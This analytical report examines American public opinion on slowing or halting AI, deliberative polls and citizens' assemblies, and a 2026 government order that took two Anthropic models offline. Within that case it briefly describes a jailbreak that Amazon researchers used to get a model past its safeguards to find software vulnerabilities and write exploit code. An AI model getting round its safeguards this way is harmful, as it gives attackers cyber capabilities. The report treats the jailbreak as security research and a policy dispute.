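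| Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 3% a lot, 21% some, 29% not so much, 45% none |
| Importance of guardrails for AI | 74% very, 17% somewhat |
| Require companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |

The first option read in full, "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated". This is a pause with a condition that is fairly easy to meet. Someone who thinks a competent laboratory could evaluate a model in three months may have been choosing a three-month pause. The ban in the AI Policy Institute's June survey required proof of safety, which could take decades.

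This might be why a larger share chose "stop" here (30%) than preferred the institute's ban to safety standards (21%). The polls also offered different alternatives, and Quinnipiac surveyed adults instead of likely voters. The events of the summer may have had some effect too, but these two polls aren't enough to isolate it.

Slowing down had 17 points more support than stopping. With a sample like that of Quinnipiac's March poll, the margin of error on that lead would be about 6 points, so slowing down was clearly the more popular option. Together the two options had 77%, so it would be accurate to report that three-quarters of Americans want companies to slow or stop AI, but badly wrong to report that three-quarters want to halt it.

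73% of respondents were concerned about human survival and only 30% wanted to stop AI development, so at least 43% were concerned but did not choose stopping. They may think the risk is small, or that going slower would be enough. Some may also expect that companies or other countries would ignore a pause.

The 86% figure measures support for the policy closest to what Amodei and Altman proposed. It is more convincing than most lopsided results because the question mentioned a drawback, but that drawback is mild for people who already want AI to slow down. Quinnipiac didn't ask whether they would accept the standards if medical research took longer or China moved ahead.

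### Human control, jobs and China

NORC, whose surveys draw on a randomly recruited panel, worked with the Associated Press to poll 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". The margin of error was ±2.9 points.

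This question measures opinion about speed, and people who think AI is moving too fast may not want the government to act. The poll's questions about government priorities are closer to policy. About 8 in 10 people said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

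That last result is awkward for Trump, whose main objection to a slowdown is China. In the same poll, 67% disapproved of how he was handling AI. Fox News asked registered voters about the choice more directly in a December 2025 survey. 8 in 10 favored careful development to manage potential risks, and 2 in 10 favored rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025).

Still, voters might answer differently if a pollster told them that a slowdown would let China overtake the United States. The AP-NORC poll let respondents rate several goals as important, so they never had to choose between them. The Fox News question paired speed with competition without specifying how likely the United States was to lose.

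### Opinion had already turned

Quinnipiac asked whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, using the same words before and after the developers' call for a slowdown. That makes this question the best test of whether the developers changed anyone's mind. The share answering "more harm" rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, and was 53% in September (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

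The margin of error in March was ±3.3 points. If September's was similar, the margin on the change between the two polls is

$$\sqrt{3.3^2 + 3.3^2} \approx 4.7 \text{ points}$$

The true change since March was therefore probably between a fall of about 7 points and a rise of about 3. A large rise on this question after the summer's warnings is very unlikely, though people could have become more afraid of rogue AI without changing their view of AI's effect on their daily lives.

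Opinion about speed is harder to compare, because different pollsters asked about it:

| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, early 2026 | 60% | About a third | – | – |
| Pew, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

Compared with Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), the AP-NORC poll shows almost no change between February and September. But Pew counted people who were not sure, and the AP-NORC answers leave almost no room for them. Excluding the unsure, 75% of Pew's respondents said "too quickly", so the AP-NORC figure would look like a fall of 11 points. The Fox News poll reported in Bevan's *To AI or Not To AI?* (2026) suggests a small rise instead, but it covered only voters and asked about the "use" of AI. These comparisons give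 different results, and none shows that the call made many more people think AI was moving too fast.

The 86% who supported safety standards in Quinnipiac's poll are 6 points above the 80% who chose safety rules over speed in Gallup's 2025 survey, but the gap may not reflect a rise in support. Question format could easily explain it, since Gallup made people choose between the two options, while Quinnipiac asked only whether they supported the standards.

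General worry about AI has hardly changed since 2023. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The figure was 37% in 2021 and also 52% in 2023. Most of that rise came around the time ChatGPT made AI familiar, three years before AI company chiefs called for a slowdown.

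So the public probably didn't learn its caution from Amodei. The executives moved towards a position that most Americans already held. The call may have changed how many people would choose a pause over a slowdown, but we can't tell, because in March Quinnipiac asked only whether AI was moving faster than people had expected. It would also be hard to credit any change to the call alone, since Coxon's resignation and OpenAI's release of Astra were in the news in the same fortnight.

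### Party, gender and age

About three-quarters of Democrats in the AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. The two parties differed much less when Quinnipiac University asked in March whether development was faster than they had expected:

| | Very concerned about AI | Pace faster than expected |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 38% | 51% |
| Democrats | 49% | 58% |
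| Independents | 42% | 50% |
| Republicans | 28% | 51% |
| Women | 44% | 56% |
| Men | 32% | 45% |
| Generation Z (born 1997–2008) | 35% | 54% |
| Baby boomers (born 1946–1964) | 39% | 54% |
| Silent Generation (born 1928–1945) | 31% | 42% |

Republicans seem to notice the speed nearly as often as Democrats do but are less likely to mind it. This may be partly because they put more weight on economic growth and competing with China, as they did in the AP-NORC poll. Loyalty to Trump could matter too, but his comments in September can't fully explain the gap, because Democrats were already more likely to favour a slower pace in the December 2025 Fox News poll.

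The party gap shrinks again when the question is about rules. According to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, 88% of Democrats and 79% each of Republicans and independents chose the rules in Gallup's 2025 poll. A politician who wants Republican support for a slowdown would probably get more of it by proposing safety standards that slow AI down than by proposing a slowdown directly.

About 4 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on AI. Even among Democrats and Republicans, only about half thought their own party was better equipped to deal with it.

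Women were 12 points more likely than men to be very concerned in March, and they were also more likely to favour a slower pace in the Fox News poll. The experts Pew surveyed showed a similar gender gap, so the difference probably isn't only because women are less likely to work in technology.

Age has a less consistent effect. In the AP-NORC poll, adults under 30 were more worried about the speed of AI than people aged 60 and over. But when Pew asked about AI in daily life, people aged 65 and over were the most likely to be more concerned than excited, at 59%, compared with 55% of those under 30. Older people may dislike AI without feeling that it is changing their lives quickly, while young people may worry more about its speed because many are trying to start careers.

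Young adults have changed the most. The share of those under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026, and 73% of them now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% in 2024. If they keep these attitudes as they get older, support for slowing AI could grow even if nobody else changes their mind.

### Where developers and the public still differ

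Most of the public and most of the AI company chiefs who spoke up in September wanted AI to advance more slowly, under independent checks, without stopping altogether. In the 2024 surveys, most experts were already worried about weak regulation, but they weren't asked about a slowdown. In September, the main opponents of a slowdown were Zuckerberg and the Trump administration, so the disagreement was no longer simply between people who build AI and everyone else.

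The agreement is thinner than it looks, because "slower" doesn't mean the same thing to both sides. Altman wants development to be slower than it otherwise could be, and Amodei says that progress will still seem fast. Suppose that AI research starts moving twice as fast as it did in February, and a pacing agreement then cuts the rate by a quarter. The result would be

$$2 \times 0.75 = 1.5$$

times February's pace. The companies could truthfully say that they had slowed down, while the 63% of Americans who thought AI was advancing too quickly in February would be watching it advance 50% faster.

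The 30% who want to stop are further from the executives' position, though perhaps not as far as "stop" suggests. Amodei wants evaluators to confirm that companies have taken enough time to make their models safe. If evaluators could delay a model until they were satisfied, the result for that model would be close to what the 30% chose. His plan gives evaluators access, but he doesn't say in its first step that they could block anything.

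Lack of trust is a bigger problem for the companies' plan. Its second step relies on the companies to agree among themselves how fast to go, but only 24% of Americans have at least some trust in the companies' leaders. Government involvement would help make such an agreement legitimate, but few people trust the government on AI either. Independent experts are the obvious candidates to supervise it, since they came first in every earlier poll that offered them as an option.

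The two groups also fear different things. Amodei was persuaded by AI that helps to build its successors and by agents that act on their own. The public worries more about people misusing AI, by 52% to 33%, and rates protecting workers about as highly as keeping AI under control. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing jobs to AI, including his own. An evaluator at Anthropic who checks models for signs of rebellion can't prevent those losses, and a slowdown would only give Theusch longer to prepare.

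## What people think after hearing the arguments

Most people who tell a pollster they want AI stopped haven't recently heard an argument against stopping it. Their support might not last through a real campaign, in which companies would point out the downsides of a halt. Researchers can test this by giving people arguments on both sides before asking their opinion, and since 2024 several have done so for milder limits on AI.

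### A talk about extinction at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the danger of superintelligence. Nate Soares, the book's co-author and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then led a conversation for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments collected from colleagues. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

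*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how 89 attendees answered the same anonymous questions before and after the event. The main question was how likely future AI would be to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Attendees chose one of seven probability ranges.

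The mean answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which exaggerates the change because the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of another. Of the 89 attendees, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer twice.

| How much they had heard about the topic before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
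|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their views the most. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, though only two of the ten experts changed their answers. People who already knew the arguments also had less reason to change their views in either direction.

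The audience was not representative of the public. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. People who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title may also be easier to persuade. Another 40 attendees answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because they were unconvinced, the results overstate the shift.

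The study had no control group, and some attendees may have felt they should report more worry after a talk on extinction. Soares gave the talk and was also an author of the study. Attendees weren't asked what anyone should do about the risk. In the AIMS survey, perceived risk was the best predictor of support for a ban, so the talk may have raised support for one, but the event provides no direct evidence of this.

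### Ten arguments, then a choice

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland uses a more representative sample and a more balanced set of arguments. Its respondents read a briefing, rate arguments for and against each proposal, and then decide. In July and August 2025, 1,202 adults from opt-in panels spent about 20 minutes reading the text that the program's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives in full.

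The briefing described benefits, including new drugs and trillions of dollars of economic growth, and then harms. It mentioned that some experts fear AI could become uncontrollable and that others think this fear is exaggerated. Respondents rated five arguments for and five against the first proposal, government-approved testing of new AI programs that make important decisions about people.

| Proposal | Found each argument for it convincing | Found each argument against it convincing | Favoured it in the end |
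|---|---|---|---|
| Test AI before it makes decisions on loans, jobs or benefits | 77–84% | 59–69% | 79% |
| Audit such AI once it is in use | No separate arguments | No separate arguments | 78% |
| Make companies disclose how they trained their AI | 78–80% | 59–66% | 74% |
| Label deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) | 83–84% | 53–57% | 80% |
| Ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 82% | 53–56% | 80% |
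| Seek a treaty banning weapons that fire without a human decision | 74–81% | 60–64% | 74% |

Majorities found every argument on both sides at least somewhat convincing. The warning that officials could build their own biases into the tests convinced 69%, and 79% wanted the tests, so at least 48% (69 + 79 − 100) accepted the warning and still wanted them. Steven Kull, who directs the Program for Public Consultation, concludes that the public is wary of government regulation but warier of unconstrained AI. Between 33% and 47% found the arguments for testing "very convincing", compared with 19% to 25% for the arguments against, which supports his conclusion.

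Some of the support for the tests was lukewarm. Respondents rated the proposal from 0 to 10, with 5 meaning "just tolerable", and 70% gave it more than 5. At least 9 of the 79 percentage points of support therefore came from people who found it tolerable at best. A large majority favoured testing after hearing objections, but the survey didn't measure opinion before the arguments, so it can't show whether the objections reduced support.

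The weapons treaty is the closest of these proposals to a halt on powerful AI, because it would prohibit a whole class of AI system. One argument against it was that AI weapons would be more accurate and that countries and terrorist groups outside the treaty would gain an advantage. The second point closely resembles Trump's objection to slowing down. The argument convinced 60% of respondents, yet 74% favoured the treaty, so at least 34% were convinced by the argument and still favoured the treaty. Evidently, people can fear falling behind and still support a ban. A ban on superintelligence could be harder to defend, though, because it could mean giving up benefits such as cancer cures, which few people expect from autonomous weapons.

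The programme asked again in February 2026, surveying 2,509 adults. *Common Ground 2026* (Program for Public Consultation, 2026) reports that 79% favoured a treaty against such weapons and 77% favoured one to "regulate large-scale AI programs". The second treaty is more relevant to powerful AI but further from a halt, since regulated companies could keep building it.

### How a deliberative poll works

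Reading arguments alone at a screen is different from discussing them with people who disagree. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and resources to consider it properly. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, and *Beyond Polarization* (2026) describe the procedure:

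1. Organisers poll a random, representative sample of the public.
2. Participants read a vetted briefing with arguments for and against each proposal.
3. They discuss the proposals in small groups, usually with three to six items on the agenda.
4. They draft and rank questions, which they put to a panel of experts who disagree with one another.
5. Organisers repeat the original poll and compare the answers.

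Some organisers also poll a control group that doesn't deliberate. Without one, they can't tell whether opinions changed because of the discussion or because of something in the news that week.

Hewitt and colleagues examined four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, one of them about AI chatbots. On average, the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. They then had 4,088 people talk to chatbots, mostly about the proposals from those polls. Opinions tended to move in the same directions as in the polls, but the party gap didn't shrink. Meeting people from the other party may therefore help narrow the gap in a way that information alone does not.

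Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, ran two deliberative polls on AI in late 2025. The first, described in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, concerned a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as work, healthcare and housing. It had 202 participants from across the country and a national control group of 273. If both were simple random samples, the margin of error on a difference between their final answers would be about

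$$\sqrt{6.9^2 + 5.9^2} \approx 9 \text{ points}$$

Comparing the same people's answers before and after is usually more precise, but a deliberative poll of this size could still miss a modest change in opinion.

The second, in November, brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash as partners. Academics and nonprofits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing for balance. Participants liked agents for low-risk tasks. They were cautious about using them for medical and financial tasks, but were more open to it if users had to approve the final action.

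Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) gives the guiding questions as "How should AI agents be used?" and "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?" Both presuppose that companies will deploy agents. A balanced briefing can't correct for that, because the questions already restrict the possible answers to a fairly narrow range.

### Assemblies that grew warmer towards AI

Members of a citizens' assembly are also chosen partly by lot, but they write recommendations together instead of only answering a questionnaire. Three recent ones dealt with AI:

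| | Letters sent | Volunteers | Members | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 2024 | 16,200 | 1,170 | 60 | Three weekends |
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 7,000 | 177 | 40 | Two weekends |
| Snohomish County, Washington, 2026 | 15,000 | – | 29 | Three weekends |

Missions Publiques, an organisation that runs public consultations, reports how participants in Belgium answered before and after the meetings, on a scale from 1 to 5. Average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8, and worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Agreement that AI threatens employment fell further, from 2.9 to 1.5. The organisers warn that these figures apply only to the people who took part.

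Members of the Swiss assembly also had a more favourable view of AI by the end, on average, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). Arnesen, Tai and Serban note that earlier research found deliberative polling can increase optimism about AI.

The Harvard audience became more worried after hearing the arguments, while the Belgians became less worried. The most obvious explanation is that the two groups heard different things. The Harvard event was about extinction. The Belgian panel spent its first afternoon watching demonstrations of 15 uses of AI, in areas such as health and job placement. The groups and questions were too different for a strict comparison, but it would be a mistake to assume that information alone makes people support or oppose limits.

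Members became more positive about AI but still wanted rules. The Swiss assembly called for a federal AI office, an independent audit body, limits on how far AI systems make decisions on their own, and long-term funding for AI research. In Snohomish County, members advised the local government to try new uses of AI in pilot projects first and keep people responsible for decisions, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. None of the Swiss assembly's 20 proposals was for a halt, even though the assembly wrote in its preamble that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics".

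### Does informed opinion carry more authority?

A rule based on opinions that people formed on the spot for a pollster could lose support as soon as its drawbacks appear. Deliberation gives people a chance to learn about them first. Hewitt and colleagues add that deliberation respects participants' autonomy, because those who change their minds do so mainly for reasons they accept. Nenad Stojanović, a co-founder of the association that ran the Swiss assembly, told the EPFL AI Center that an assembly turns "intuitive opinion into reflective judgment". Deliberation can also improve what Schmidt calls throughput legitimacy, since people who dislike the result can at least see that somebody heard their side.

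These findings depend on the briefing, which the organisers choose. The EPFL AI Center organised the Swiss assembly and helped pay for it, and its co-director, Marcel Salathé, gave the introduction to AI. Members rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, which suggests he came across as fair, but newcomers to a subject can't easily notice what a speaker has left out. The Belgian organisers tried to avoid this problem by skipping the opening lecture and letting members choose the themes, but the demonstrations probably shaped the discussion instead. Organisers could ask both opponents and supporters of a halt to approve the briefing. Better still, they could give different briefings to randomly chosen groups and see whether the groups reached the same conclusion.

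Small numbers are a harder problem. A random sample of forty people would have a margin of error of about ±15 points, and assembly members are not a random sample, because they have to volunteer. In Switzerland, only 177 of the 7,000 people invited (2.5%) were willing and available. They were more educated and less often on the political right than the other people who answered the invitation survey. Organisers can correct for education when they pick the final group, but it is much harder to correct for willingness to spend two weekends talking about AI.

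People who didn't attend an assembly may also reject its result. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) argues that assemblies can narrow the gap between citizens and politicians if citizens trust the members and politicians seriously consider the proposals. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) points out that assemblies' decisions are not always binding, though in Ireland a parliamentary committee reviews them. The Snohomish County Council promised in advance to respond to its assembly, but not to follow its recommendations.

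The problem would be severe if an assembly opposed a halt that most voters said they wanted. Overruling the voters because 40 better-informed people disagreed would look undemocratic, but ignoring the assembly would make it pointless. An assembly is probably more useful for producing arguments that other citizens can read before a vote than for replacing the vote. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025), which Fishkin co-wrote, examines whether automated moderation could let far more people deliberate, which would reduce the gap between participants and everyone else.

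Assemblies could also help with decisions that are too urgent for deliberation. In *What an AI Citizens Assembly Should and Should Not Decide*, Xiyue (2026) proposes that assemblies set the limits of emergency action in advance. Officials could then respond quickly to a dangerous AI system, and the public would know that the response stayed within limits ordinary citizens had helped to set.

### No one put a halt to the participants

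None of these exercises asked people to choose whether to slow, pause or ban the development of powerful AI, so it is still unknown whether the majorities for a pause in ordinary polls would hold up after a fair debate. The results for testing and for the weapons treaty are mildly encouraging for supporters of limits. But the Belgian and Swiss results suggest that a halt could lose support if people spent much of their time learning what AI can do for them.

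A deliberative poll can ask directly whether to halt a technology project, as South Korea's did in 2017 when it asked whether to resume or halt the construction of two nuclear reactors. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes how organisers measured opinion before participants received any information, after they had studied the materials, and again after a three-day session. This let them separate the effect of reading from the effect of discussion. Organisers of a similar poll on AI would first have to define which systems the halt covered and what would end it, which is harder than identifying two reactors.

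They would also need real people. In that paper, AI agents built from the Korean participants' survey records debated the reactors, but they reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor the way those opinions changed.

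## A halt in practice: the US government orders two AI models withdrawn

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two most advanced AI models. Anthropic responded by switching them off for everyone. Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI. Anthropic remained free to develop new models, so this was a withdrawal rather than a pause. Both models were back by 1 July.

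### A framework that companies could decline

Ten days before the withdrawal order, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. This followed Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that officials worried about hackers getting hold of it. The executive order created a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could share information about such flaws. It also called for a framework under which developers would let the government examine frontier models before release.

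Both arrangements were voluntary. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes a clause denying that the order authorised any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that Trump couldn't lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute authorising it.

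Some observers expected the framework to become compulsory in practice. The forum post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* noted that the review period had fallen from 90 days in a leaked draft to 30. It described the order as a step toward licensing and called the administration's decision to classify the details "egregious".

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable, the public version, refuses many requests related to hacking. Mythos has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

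Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

Americans could legally have kept using both models, but the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available, so most customers lost only a product they had been able to use for three days.

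*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, gives the two legal grounds in the letter. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence because a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

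The department fairly regularly sends private letters of this kind to companies exporting chips to China, but this one went much further. Mayer Brown points out that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, as distinct from its source code or its weights (the numbers that training produces). It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as an export. Congress was still considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests some legislators thought the department lacked that power.

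An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the department's authority. Companies had little reason to expect such a novel order, though its novelty doesn't make it unlawful.

### What the government was afraid of

The government didn't publish the letter. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials feared China, Russia or other countries of concern could put the models to military use. But News Times reports that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary, so he seems to have named a danger without giving evidence for it.

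The evidence was apparently a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to the administration, as reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously.

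Anthropic says the jailbreak revealed nothing dangerous. When it repeated the tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the order, that applying this standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The government never said what its standard was. If it required a model to have no jailbreaks at all, it would have that effect, since no developer knows how to achieve that.

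Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to call the flaw minor, and officials may have had secret intelligence that made the flaw look worse. But anyone with Amazon's report could test Anthropic's claim about weaker models.

### What changed before the models returned

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
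| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes the licence requirement, and Anthropic switches both models off |
| 26 June | The department lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to catch the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

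According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, it is hard to see why the old ones justified a worldwide order. The department may have cared more about Anthropic's attitude than about the flaw, or it may not have consulted its own testers before issuing the order.

In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements, and to alter the list of approved organisations "at any time".

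### From one order to something like licensing

On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, gave it only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI complied but objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

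A White House official denied that the administration approves AI releases. But ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which carries a CNBC report, cites two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was deciding who got early access. The denial could be true in a narrow legal sense, because a company that had just watched a competitor lose its best product would be reluctant to refuse even a request it was legally free to refuse.

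Critics with different politics call this licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours technological progress, described the executive order as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The progressive Center for American Progress reached much the same conclusion. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that presidents may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but it wants Congress to attach conditions, including mandatory disclosure and review by the courts.

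The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and kept it secret. In October, Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, published the analysis *The Many Open Questions* on the legal site Lawfare. It lists what outsiders still didn't know: which models the framework covered, who had seen it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

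Conner worries most about favouritism. A president could give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other, or hold back one company's model while a rival's went on sale. Conner gives no evidence that this has happened, but if the rules and the list of approved users are both secret, favouritism would be hard for anyone outside the government to detect.

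### Wanting the power, doubting who holds it

A month before the withdrawal, CBS News asked 2,064 adults whether US government policy would make sure that AI "is used in appropriate ways". About two-thirds said it probably wouldn't (47%) or certainly wouldn't (20%), while 26% said it probably would and 6% said it certainly would. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that majorities in every age group and at every education level were doubtful.

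No pollster seems to have asked whether the government was right to order the withdrawal. The closest poll is Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which questioned 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, while both models were offline. When asked whom they trusted more to determine whether "the model" was safe, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation. This is probably the same survey as the Verasight poll on industry-written rules, since the sample size and several results match.

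People with an opinion sided with the government by roughly two to one, but most people had no opinion. On such disputes in general, 49% wanted the government to have the final say, 15% wanted the companies to have it, and 35% weren't sure.

The results by party, from CBS News and from Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), show how far support for a power can differ from confidence in the people using it:

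| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt that government policy will ensure appropriate use of AI (CBS News) | 80% | 47% |
| Support federal authority to block an AI system found to pose a risk (Verasight) | 83% | 80% |
| Want the government to have the final say in safety disputes (Verasight) | 53% | 52% |

Democrats were 33 points more doubtful than Republicans about what the government would do, but they were just as willing to let it block a model. If the two polls had reached the same Democrats, at least 63% of them would have been both doubtful of the government and willing to let it block a model. These Democrats may have been thinking of the federal government as an institution that will outlast this president, or they may have preferred a regulator they disliked to no regulator at all.

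The question about blocking also covers only a system "found to pose a risk", without specifying who makes that finding. The dispute in June was entirely about who makes it. Respondents could easily have imagined a scientific test with a published result.

The CBS News figure of 67% is ambiguous in a different way, because someone who expected the government to do nothing about AI would have given the same answer as someone who expected it to abuse its power. The first person might have welcomed the June order, so the figure is evidence of low confidence but only weak evidence that people would oppose a particular intervention.

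Two other polls from the time relate indirectly to the order. The AI Policy Institute's *Export Control Toplines* (2026), a survey of 1,023 likely voters on 18 June, found that 67% put keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies ahead of encouraging innovation, while 21% preferred encouraging innovation. The majority view matches Lutnick's stated reason for the order, though the survey didn't mention Anthropic. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026), based on interviews that began four days after the order, reports that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, the same share as in the spring. Most people probably hadn't followed the order closely enough to count it as regulation.

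More people sided with Anthropic than with the government, though, in their February dispute over the company's refusal to allow some military uses of its AI. In a poll of 1,976 adults, reported in ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 47% thought penalising Anthropic was government overreach and 29% thought it was necessary for national security. In both disputes, more people supported the side trying to restrict what AI could be used for.

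### How legitimate was the withdrawal?

The order had partial democratic consent, or input legitimacy. Voters elected the president, Congress passed the export-control law, and most Americans like the idea of a government that can block dangerous AI. But Congress wrote that law before models like these existed and hadn't voted on using it this way. The order targeted foreign nationals, who can't vote in US federal elections. Axios reports that allies also lost cyber capabilities they had relied on.

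The procedure was much worse. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21pm on a Friday, took effect immediately and gave no details of the threat. S&P Global (2026) reports that a senior Commerce Department official, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and none was required. In an emergency, a government may have to act first, but it can still explain itself afterwards. The fullest public account of this case comes from Anthropic, the company the government acted against.

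Secrecy also made it harder to dismiss the suspicion that the order came from a grudge against Anthropic. The Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" in February. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) notes that the label led some people to speculate that the government was targeting Anthropic, and that the department could end the speculation by publishing the nature of the threat and what a company must do to remove it. Even a justified order would have attracted this suspicion while the reasons were secret.

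It is unclear whether the order made anyone safer. Within three weeks it produced a better classifier and closer government testing. If Anthropic had dismissed Amazon's warning, pressure may have been the only way to get these changes. But organisations defending infrastructure lost Mythos for two weeks, while attackers could still use other models that, according to Anthropic, could do what Amazon had demonstrated just as well. On the public evidence, the benefits look small for such a drastic measure.

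Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", so its complaint about the procedure is more credible than a general objection to regulation. The case also shows that a badly run halt can alienate a developer who agrees that the government should have this power.

### Withdrawal by statute, and by choice

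The European Commission has an explicit power to do what the Commerce Department improvised. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model and ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it in the EU. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has to give its grounds and let the provider respond, though in urgent cases the response can come afterwards.

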